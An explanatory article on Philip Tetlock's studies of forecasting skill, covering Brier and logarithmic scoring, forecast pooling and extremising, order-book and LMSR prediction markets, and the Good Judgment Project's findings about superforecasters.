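# Tetlock's studies of forecasting skill and whether they carry over to prediction markets

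## How forecasts are scored, pooled and traded

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how well people predict political and economic events, and whether some people are reliably better than others. After a long study of expert political judgement, he helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament, which ran for four seasons of about nine months each. Volunteers estimated the probability of events in world affairs, and the project compared their estimates with what happened. The project invited anyone who finished a season in the top 2% of an experimental condition to join an elite group of "superforecasters" the next season.

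In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Traders don't have to state a forecast, and they earn profits, whereas Tetlock's volunteers mostly earned scores. The question of whether his findings about skill carry over to such markets has three parts: whether prices accurately reflect what skilled forecasters know, whether those forecasters profit from their knowledge, and whether an outsider can identify them from a record of profits alone.

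A market's price could be accurate even if most of the money goes to fast traders with no opinion about the event, and a good forecaster could earn steadily and still have a record that looks like luck. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) describe the problem this creates for the manager of a large market, who can see who tops the leaderboard but will find little research to help decide whether those people forecast well, trade well or were just lucky.

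### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. Each forecast's score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). These scores are then averaged over many forecasts. The best possible score is 0, and the worst is 2, given for complete certainty in something that fails to happen.

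A forecast of 70% that an event will happen implies a 30% chance that it will not. If the event happens, the score is (0.70 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it does not, the score is (0.70 − 0)² + (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. Some publications use only the "yes" term, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so scores from different studies can look further apart than they are.

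The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. For a yes-or-no question the reason is a line of algebra. If a person believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is

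2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

The report p appears only in the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.42. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.50, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.60. Under many natural-looking measures, reporting one's true belief does not give the best expected score. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, for example, the same person would do best by reporting 100%.

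The logarithmic score, another proper rule, matters for markets. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It runs from minus infinity to 0, and higher scores are better. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then occurs scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts if scores are averaged over the days a question was open. This can happen when a question asks whether an event will occur by a deadline and closes as soon as it does, because only a "no" adds the later, easier days to the average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and no chance afterwards. An honest forecaster, who says 60% and then 0%, has an expected average score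 of about 0.34. Opening with 75% instead improves it to 0.30. The Good Judgment Project also averaged daily scores, so the same caveat applies to any of its questions that could close early.

A Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so events given a 60% chance should happen about 60% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Brier's illustration used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of those occasions. The table uses the same pattern of rain for three invented forecasters.

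| Forecaster | Forecasts of rain | Rain that followed | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% on all ten days | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 60% on five days; 0% on five | 3 of 5; 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Cal | 100% on Ben's five days; 0% on the rest | 3 of 5; 0 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A Brier score equals the calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the events, which is 0.42 for everyone forecasting these ten days. Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Cal separates wet days from dry ones exactly as well as Ben does, but overconfidence cancels most of the benefit. Brier pointed out in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and observed frequencies does not establish that the forecasts are useful, since it also matters how often they come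 close to 0% or 100%.

### Pooling forecasts in a prediction poll

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and are scored on accuracy, and a formula combines their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project ran polls with people working alone and with people working in teams. Team members could share information and argue, but they submitted separate forecasts and did not have to agree.

Participants could update their forecasts as often as they liked, and each forecast counted every day until the person replaced it. For days before a person's first forecast, and for questions they skipped, the project filled in the average score of the active forecasters in the same condition, so avoiding a hard question earned no better than an average score on it. A leaderboard showed the 50 best scores.

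The simplest way to pool forecasts is to average each person's latest one. The project's main algorithm, which builds on the earlier paper *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, does three more things.

Atanasov and colleagues' procedure for pooling forecasts first discards old ones, because a probability entered two months ago may predate decisive news. For the final season, it kept the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams and the most recent 73% from teams of superforecasters.

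Next it weights people by their record. Past accuracy counted most, with smaller adjustments for frequent updating, time on the platform, and scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. In ordinary teams the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one, and among superforecasters about 13 times. For example, suppose one person says 80% and another says 40%. A plain average gives 60%, but if the first person has three times the weight of the second, the average is 70%.

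The last step is extremising, which moves the combined forecast away from 50%. If p is the weighted average, the published forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. With a = 1 the forecast does not change, and with a above 1 it moves towards 0 or 1, unless it is exactly 0.50. At a = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 0.70 becomes about 0.78, and one of 0.30 becomes about 0.22.

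Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averaged forecasts are too cautious, and so why a pooled forecast can reasonably be more confident than the average participant. One reason is that the probability scale stops at 0 and 1. If the best available estimate is 0.9, a person who errs upwards can miss by at most 0.1, while a person who errs downwards can miss by as much as 0.9, so random errors pull the mean towards the middle. Taking the median instead of the mean avoids this.

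The remaining cause affects medians as well. Sensible people make moderate forecasts because they know they are missing information, and each is right to do so. But the group as a whole is missing less than any one member. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the combined forecast should be 3/4. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases.

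How far to extremise therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps and how much they hold back. Baron and colleagues expected expert groups to hold back less. Consistent with this, the project used a = 1.5 for ordinary teams and a = 1.32 for superforecasters. It fitted these and its other settings to data from earlier seasons, so they did not depend on the answers to the questions being forecast. When forecasters start out overconfident, the best value of a can be below 1, which moves the forecast back towards 50%.

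### Contracts and order books

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents is commonly interpreted as a 30% probability that the candidate will win (Feil and Nendel, 2026, *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*). A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and has a reason to buy, which tends to push the price up. A trader who thinks it is 20% has a reason to sell, or to buy the complementary contract that pays $1 if the candidate loses. Each trader's profit depends on how much they stake as well as on how good their judgement is.

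Most markets match such people through a continuous double auction (CDA). Traders post bids (offers to buy at a stated price) and asks (offers to sell), and the list of unfilled offers is the order book. If the highest bid is 28 cents and the lowest ask is 31, nothing happens until someone accepts one of those prices or posts a better one. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that an electronic order book handles each order the instant it arrives and ranks offers by price and then by time, so traders benefit from being fast.

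Some participants, called market makers, offer to buy and sell at the same time. A market maker who buys at 28 cents and sells at 31 earns the 3-cent gap, or spread, without needing a strong view about the election. Market makers can lose money on contracts they still hold when news breaks or the contracts settle. To limit that risk, they revise or cancel their offers as information arrives, so prices in an order book can move without a trade, as Feil and Nendel point out.

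The Good Judgment Project ran continuous double auction (CDA) markets in its second and third seasons. Its contracts paid $100 instead of $1, so the price in dollars equalled the probability in per cent. Traders could see the six highest bids and the six lowest asks, and the project took the last price before midnight, Pacific time, as the market's forecast for the day.

Trading through an order book requires both a buyer and a seller. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes the extreme case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody sensible will trade with that person, so the information never reaches the price. Thin markets also discourage informed traders from posting the first order. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, observe that posting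 an order reveals what a trader knows, with little chance of a trade in return.

### The automated market maker

Hanson's remedy was to have traders share a single scoring rule, taking turns. The market always displays a probability, which anyone may replace. When the question resolves, each person receives the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one they replaced. This is an ordinary proper scoring rule when there is only one participant, but it works as a market when there are many, because each person who moves the probability is in effect betting against the previous figure.

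The version built on the logarithmic score is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). In practice traders see a program that quotes a price at every moment and will always buy or sell. For a yes-or-no question with $100 contracts, the price of "yes" is

$100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. Buying "yes" contracts raises the "yes" price, and buying "no" contracts lowers it. The larger b is, the less a given purchase moves the price.

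The Good Judgment Project set b at 250 for every question, on the advice of the company that supplied its software. A new question opened at $50.00. If a trader then bought 100 "yes" contracts, the price rose to $59.87. Because the price climbed during the purchase, the trader paid an average of about $55 a contract, or roughly $5,500 in all. With b at 50, the same order would have raised the price to about $88.

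If the event happens, the 100 contracts pay $10,000, for a profit of about $4,500. If it does not, the trader loses the $5,500 paid for them. This profit and loss are proportional to the changes in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 50% to 59.87%. A trader who holds the contracts to the end therefore gets the same payoff as someone who corrected the market's forecast and was scored on the correction.

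The operator of a program that never refuses a trade has to cover its losses. Chen and Pennock show that these losses have a ceiling. For a question that opens with equal prices, the ceiling is b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, in units of one contract's payout. At the project's settings, that is about $17,300 a question. Chen and Pennock regard the loss as what the operator pays for information, because covering it lets an informed trader trade even when there are no other traders.

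Both designs are in use, though the large exchanges now use order books. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) lists Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket as order-book markets, and dates Polymarket's switch from a different kind of automated market maker to 2022. Futuur, a smaller platform, combines an order book with an LMSR. The Good Judgment Project ran both designs side by side in its third season, so their accuracy could be compared directly.

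Traders in the project's markets started with $10,000 in play money, which they could not cash in and which counted only towards their rank. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders stake their own money and keep their winnings or bear their losses.

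## Tetlock's long study of expert political judgement

Tetlock was collecting forecasts long before the IARPA tournament. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he dates the work to 1984, when he had just got tenure at the University of California, Berkeley. Over the next two decades he asked people who analysed politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, then scored their answers against what happened. His book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment*, came out in 2005, with a new edition in 2017. It reports that some experts forecast better than others, a more complicated result than the claim many people know it for, that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

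### Experts, questions and scores

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). The group included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Many were wary of having their predictions checked, so he promised them anonymity. The study had no formal competition and no public winners or losers (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

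Muehlhauser (2019) reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that each expert made predictions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. The same person could therefore be a specialist on some questions and a well-informed outsider on others. Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead.

A typical question had three possible answers: more of something, less of it, or about the same. For example, experts were asked whether the governing party would lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it, and whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay level as a share of the budget. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts rated each option from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Collins gives the example of an economic question whose options were growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.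 For such questions, Tetlock centred the middle band on the recent average and extended it half a standard deviation each way. If growth follows a bell curve, the middle band then has about a 38% chance and each outer band about 31%, so the options start out almost equally likely.

Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts by 2003, while Tetlock's own later articles mention 28,000 or 29,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each option in a three-option question separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

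Tetlock needed precise questions because experts' ordinary language is hard to check. Someone who says an event "might happen" could mean anything from 10% to 90%, as Tetlock and his co-authors noted in 2014. Numerical forecasts let him apply the same scoring rules to everyone. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, he explains that he used many questions so that the peculiarities of individual cases would cancel out.

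Tetlock reported calibration and discrimination separately. His calibration scores square the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a score of 0.01 means an average gap of about 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means about 20.

### Chance, simple rules and outsiders

Tetlock's lowest benchmark was the "chimp", a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. The chimp is harder to beat than it sounds because it has perfect calibration without knowing anything. When there are three options, exactly one happens, so options given a one-in-three chance come true a third of the time. However, the chimp has no discrimination.

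The table shows why a knowledgeable person can lose to it. Two invented experts each pick the right one of three options half the time, compared with a third of the time by luck. They differ only in how sure they are. When they are wrong, the other two options are equally likely to be the answer. The scores use the 0 to 2 Brier scale.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
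|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Cautious expert | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| Confident expert | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.135 | 0.042 | 0.760 |

Both experts know the same amount, but the confident one scores worse than the chimp. This kind of overconfidence was common in the study, and Tetlock called it the major finding when asked about the book years later in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance happened.

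Accounts differ slightly on how the experts compared with chance. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock say the average expert did a little better than random guessing. Tschoegl and Armstrong emphasise that, on questions with three possible outcomes, forecasters often did worse than if they had given each outcome an equal probability. Both can be true, since the average can be slightly better than chance even when many individual results are worse.

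The experts did worse against simple rules. One rule, extrapolation, predicts that whatever has been happening will continue. Another uses base rates, or how often that kind of event has happened before. The average expert did slightly worse than extrapolation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts also had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Formal statistical models beat both the simple rules and every group of people in the study. It is easy to see how such a model would forecast inflation, but a blogger at Bayesian Investor wondered what data it could have used to forecast the end of apartheid.

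Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that experts struggled to improve on extrapolation in stable periods and on random guessing in turbulent ones. This is a problem for governments that pay for forecasts, because they want help most when they suspect that the old pattern is about to break.

Surprisingly, experts forecasting in their own field did barely better than experts from other fields, and Tetlock found few signs that expertise improved either calibration or discrimination. Knowing almost nothing did hurt accuracy, though. Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did worse than both the experts and random guessing.

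Gardner and Tetlock conclude that more knowledge soon stops improving forecasts, at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper or *The Economist* attentively. Tetlock recalls in Edge (2015) that the newspaper benchmark began as a remark made to him over lunch in the late 1980s. Armstrong had reached a similar view in 1980 after reviewing about a dozen small studies, but Tetlock had far more data.

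### Hedgehogs and foxes

The average obscures a difference between two kinds of expert, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. The names come from a line of Greek poetry, made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which says that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single favourite theory, while foxes draw on several and expect exceptions.

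Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire. Experts said whether they were more like Berlin's hedgehog or his fox, and how far they agreed with statements about making decisions and living with uncertainty. Several items came from a psychological scale for "need for closure", the desire to reach a firm answer and stick to it. The two groups also reasoned differently in writing. Hedgehogs piled up arguments on one side and wrote "moreover", while foxes changed direction and wrote "however". Hedgehogs were also much more willing to call something certain or impossible.

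Gardner and Tetlock describe two overlapping groups. The chimp, which stands for random guessing, would have soundly beaten the hedgehogs. The foxes would have narrowly beaten the chimp and sometimes the extrapolation rule. So a difference in thinking style was enough to put experts above or below chance, but even the foxes did not do as well as the statistical models.

Hedgehogs did worst on long-term questions in their own field, according to Tetlock's summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. One would expect specialists to have the greatest advantage there. One explanation is that people with a favourite theory can use their extra knowledge to find more evidence for it, so their confidence grows faster than their accuracy.

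Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Gardner and Tetlock put the predictive value of doctorates, tenured posts and even Nobel Prizes at close to zero. Famous experts were, if anything, worse forecasters. Television producers and editors like guests who take a clear position and defend it, as hedgehogs tend to do. Tschoegl and Armstrong remark that a debate between two foxes would get lost in nuance.

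Foxes also had a weakness. When Tetlock had experts work through many ways events could unfold, more foxes than hedgehogs gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. People who see merit in every scenario may give too much weight to all of them.

Tschoegl and Armstrong also defend hedgehogs as a source of information. Tschoegl had forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, whose clients read several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. An optimistic and a pessimistic hedgehog can mark the two ends of that range. In Tetlock's data, the average hedgehog forecast also differed little from the average fox forecast, so much of the error in individual hedgehogs' forecasts would cancel out in a pool with enough of them on both sides. A market, or any other method of combining forecasts, can therefore be accurate even if some participants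 forecast poorly.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who builds forecasting models from game theory, objected to Tetlock's sample. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argues that Tetlock chose people for how many facts they knew, and that there was never much reason to think facts alone make someone good at prediction. Few scholars of world politics apply general theories rigorously and quantitatively, so he thinks that approach has not been fairly tested. Tetlock's results partly support him, since formal models beat everyone. They give less support to hedgehogs who apply a big theory by intuition, as most hedgehogs in the study did.

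### Adjusting the scores in the experts' favour

Experts who had done badly often said that the event they predicted had nearly happened, or that it would still happen later. Others said they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate a danger than to miss it. Tetlock knew that some of these excuses might be valid, so he rescored the forecasts in ways that gave experts the benefit of the doubt.

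Raw scores penalise experts who face harder questions, such as those about a country in turmoil rather than a stable one. One adjustment corrected for this by comparing each expert's score with the score from always predicting the base rate on the same questions. If a type of event happens 10% of the time, always predicting 10% gets a Brier score of 0.18. If it happens half the time, always predicting 50% gets 0.50. A score of 0.30 is therefore poor on the first set of questions and good on the second.

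Another adjustment allowed for experts' values. Tetlock and Mellers describe two analysts who are equally good at telling stable governments from unstable ones. They make different errors because one would rather raise many false alarms than miss a single collapse, while the other would rather miss several collapses than raise one false alarm. Tetlock could give a lighter penalty to whichever kind of error an expert considered less serious. This tended to help hedgehogs, who predicted too much change.

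Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance to a coup that fails at the last moment. The squared error would normally be 0.64, because the outcome is scored as 0. It falls to 0.25 if the scorer counts the failed coup as 0.3 of a success.

These changes narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not reverse it. They also show how disputable a score can be. Hedgehogs used such excuses more than foxes did, so a scorer who accepts them freely rewards the people who are slowest to admit a mistake.

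Near-miss scoring can help or hurt the same group of forecasters, depending on which near misses the scorer takes seriously. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues provide an example from a small set of long-range questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997. By 2022 they could score forecasts made 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

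The nuclear result is also an exception to the finding that specialists have no advantage. This exception is tentative because the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the experts had little time to think.

### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought that it underrated experts. Writing on Econlib (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's methodological appendix that questions should not strike the experts as dumb. Experts tend to find a question dumb when they all agree on the answer, so the rule excluded the subjects on which they were most likely to be right. On this reading, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but not that they are wrong about the settled core of their subject.

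Caplan returned to the point on Econlib (2007), arguing that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into sensible categories, which helped the chimp. In the growth question, for example, placing the dividing lines at 1.75% and 3.25% took a good deal of knowledge about the economy. If the options had been ten equal bands between −20% and 20%, an expert would have ruled out most of them at once, while the chimp would have spread its guesses over all ten.

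Caplan is right that an easier mix of questions would have widened the experts' lead over chance. His criticism is weaker against the other comparisons, because extrapolation rules and experts from other fields faced the same questions and would also do well on easy ones. Anyone who reads the news can predict that a secure government will survive the month. Defending the value of specialist knowledge would require questions that specialists find easy and educated outsiders don't. Such questions surely exist, but Tetlock's data can't show how common they are. In a comment under Caplan's first post, Hanson, the designer of the automated market maker, called Caplan's idea a fine hypothesis and said he hoped someone would test it.

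Tetlock has since said that he wants questions that are neither impossible nor trivially easy. Asking who will be US president in 25 years guarantees failure, and asking whether Pakistan is likelier than Ireland to build nuclear weapons guarantees success, so neither question reveals much about the person answering.

Tetlock and Caplan agree that the popular version of the result overstates how badly experts did. Tetlock and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that reviewers had often exaggerated the experts' failures, and that the study did not show experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he associated the use of the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit with the politician Michael Gove and the comedian John Cleese, and called it a somewhat dangerous misreading. The chimp comparison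 has some basis, because many experts, and hedgehogs as a group, scored worse than they would have by giving every outcome equal probability. But this was largely because they were overconfident, and a reader who discounted their confidence could still learn something from their forecasts. The undergraduates' scores are another reason not to replace experts with people who know less.

### No selected forecasters and no market

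Tetlock grouped people by thinking style, background and field, and compared the average accuracy of each group. He did not follow the best individual forecasters through a new set of questions to see whether they remained the most accurate. Among 284 people, a few will have outstanding records by luck alone, so the study could not establish whether the top scorers had a lasting skill. Later work on superforecasters provided the evidence that it was possible to identify such people and develop their talent.

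The study also did not show how well the experts could have forecast. They worked alone, without public rankings, and had little to gain from extra effort. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best performance. Tetlock also could not assign thinking styles at random, so the foxes' better scores don't prove that teaching hedgehogs to think like foxes would improve their forecasts.

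Tetlock's experts also did not stake money on their forecasts or trade against people who disagreed. A bad forecast only lowered their score, which nobody else could connect with their name. In a market, an overconfident hedgehog might lose money to a cautious fox and have less to trade with next time, or might be rich enough to keep moving the price in the wrong direction for years.

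## What the Good Judgment Project showed about individual skill

The IARPA tournament let researchers test whether the best forecasters stay good, which Tetlock had not tested in his first study. Thousands of people answered hundreds of short-term questions over several seasons, so researchers could pick out the leaders in one season and see how they did in the next.

### The tournament

The tournament followed a 2011 report from the US National Academy of Sciences on the quality of intelligence analysis. According to Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a key theme of the report was that the agencies should systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. IARPA then funded five university-based teams to compete at collecting and combining forecasts. It chose the questions, and each team recruited its own forecasters. The 2016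 article *Superforecasting* puts the total over four years at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project beat an official control group by 60% in the first season and 78% in the second, and beat rivals such as the University of Michigan and MIT by 30% to 70%. Kokotajlo (2019) collects these figures in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* and takes them to be percentage reductions in Brier score. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second season, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

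Those margins don't by themselves show that individuals differ in skill, because better formulas for combining forecasts would have helped a team of ordinary forecasters too. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to finding talented people, training forecasters, putting them in teams, giving the best of them teams of their own, and using new formulas of this kind.

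Most of the evidence about individuals comes from the first two seasons. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes them in detail. The first season began with 2,246 participants, 653 of them in prediction markets, and the second with 1,648. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests. Most were men (83%) and US citizens (76%), and the average age was 36. The project paid people who answered enough questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

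In those two seasons, 199 questions closed after an average of a little over three months. They included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, who would win Taiwan's presidential election, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt.

The project randomly assigned its first-season participants to twelve groups, which combined three training conditions (none, probability training or scenario training) with four ways of forecasting: alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a market. At the end of the season, it put the top five people from each group, 60 in all, into five elite teams of 12. Three of the twelve groups were markets, so some of these first superforecasters had presumably qualified by trading.

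### From one season to the next

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as a tendency to do consistently well, relative to other people, across many questions. Participants could choose easier questions, so Mellers and colleagues (2015) compared each person's score on a question with the scores of everyone else who answered it, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They left out the average scores that the project had filled in for skipped questions, and kept only the 743 people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions.

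In one test, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. By then the typical person had answered about 15 of them. If those early scores had been luck, the two groups should have done equally well on the other 174 questions. Instead they stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two seasons.

Another test used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people. It was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect consistency, but it was that high only because there were many questions. The standard formula for test length implies that people's scores on any two questions would correlate at only about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on whether one counts all 199 questions or the 121 that the average person answered. A record of 25 questions would have a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.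 A single scored forecast therefore gives almost no information about a person's skill, and an observer needs dozens to judge it clearly.

According to Kokotajlo, the correlation between forecasters' scores from one year to the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If only luck determined the scores, the correlation would be zero and only about 2% of superforecasters, or roughly one of the original 60, would return to the top 2%.

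Forecasters selected for outstanding scores should do somewhat worse the next year even if they are skilled, because they were probably also lucky, and the luck should not repeat. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, people chosen from the top 2% should lose about a third of their lead over the average the following year, and only about 27% of them should make the top 2% again. The superforecasters' average score did not show this regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues found none in the second season, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports none for two years in a row.

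The superforecasters therefore held their position better than their individual skill would predict, probably because the project changed their circumstances as soon as it selected them. In elite teams they had able colleagues, a title to live up to and strong motivation, which could have made up for the luck they lost. The correlation of 0.65 better indicates how well a good forecaster's record predicts later performance when nobody intervenes.

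Even that figure may partly reflect the conditions people worked in. Forecasters whose experimental condition continued into the second season stayed in it, so someone in a well-run team kept that advantage. But training and teamwork together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy in the 2015 analysis, too little to explain most of the stability. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, and that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate.

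### Training, teamwork and selection

The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases) and to average estimates from different sources. It also warned them about common errors such as overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports their view. There was reason to doubt that it would work, because whole courses in statistics often fail to stop people from misjudging probabilities, as Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Good Judgment Project*.

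The table gives average Brier scores in the second season, on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions that were open for at least a month. It groups forecasts by when people made them.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
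| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, trained individuals had error scores 8% lower than untrained individuals, untrained teams 18% lower, and trained teams 28% lower. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained individuals. Their forecasts in the first week were as good as untrained individuals' forecasts in the last week, when much more was known.

Training took less than an hour and had a small but surprisingly lasting benefit. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years. However, in the second season, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones during the first week of a question.

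Teamwork had a larger effect. In the first season, people who could see the spread of other people's forecasts did better than those who could not, and people in teams did better still, so discussion helped beyond letting people see each other's numbers. Team members exchanged news articles and criticised one another's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Groups can also talk themselves into a shared mistake, but the project had taught its teams how to question each other constructively.

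Training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination, but every group remained somewhat overconfident. When people gave an event a 100% chance, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

Good methods can still produce poor forecasts on a particular question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

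The project randomly assigned training and teamwork, so it could estimate their effects by comparing groups. It couldn't do this for selection, because superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy and then given elite teammates, and no comparable group of top performers remained in ordinary teams. Their lead in the table therefore reflects both their own skill and any benefit from their new teams.

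### What accurate forecasters had in common

Before each season, participants took tests of reasoning, political knowledge and thinking style. Mellers and colleagues compared their scores with their forecasting accuracy over the two seasons. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on a measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
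| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning test | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | 0.20 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Test of resisting an obvious wrong answer | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox, not a hedgehog | 0.09 |

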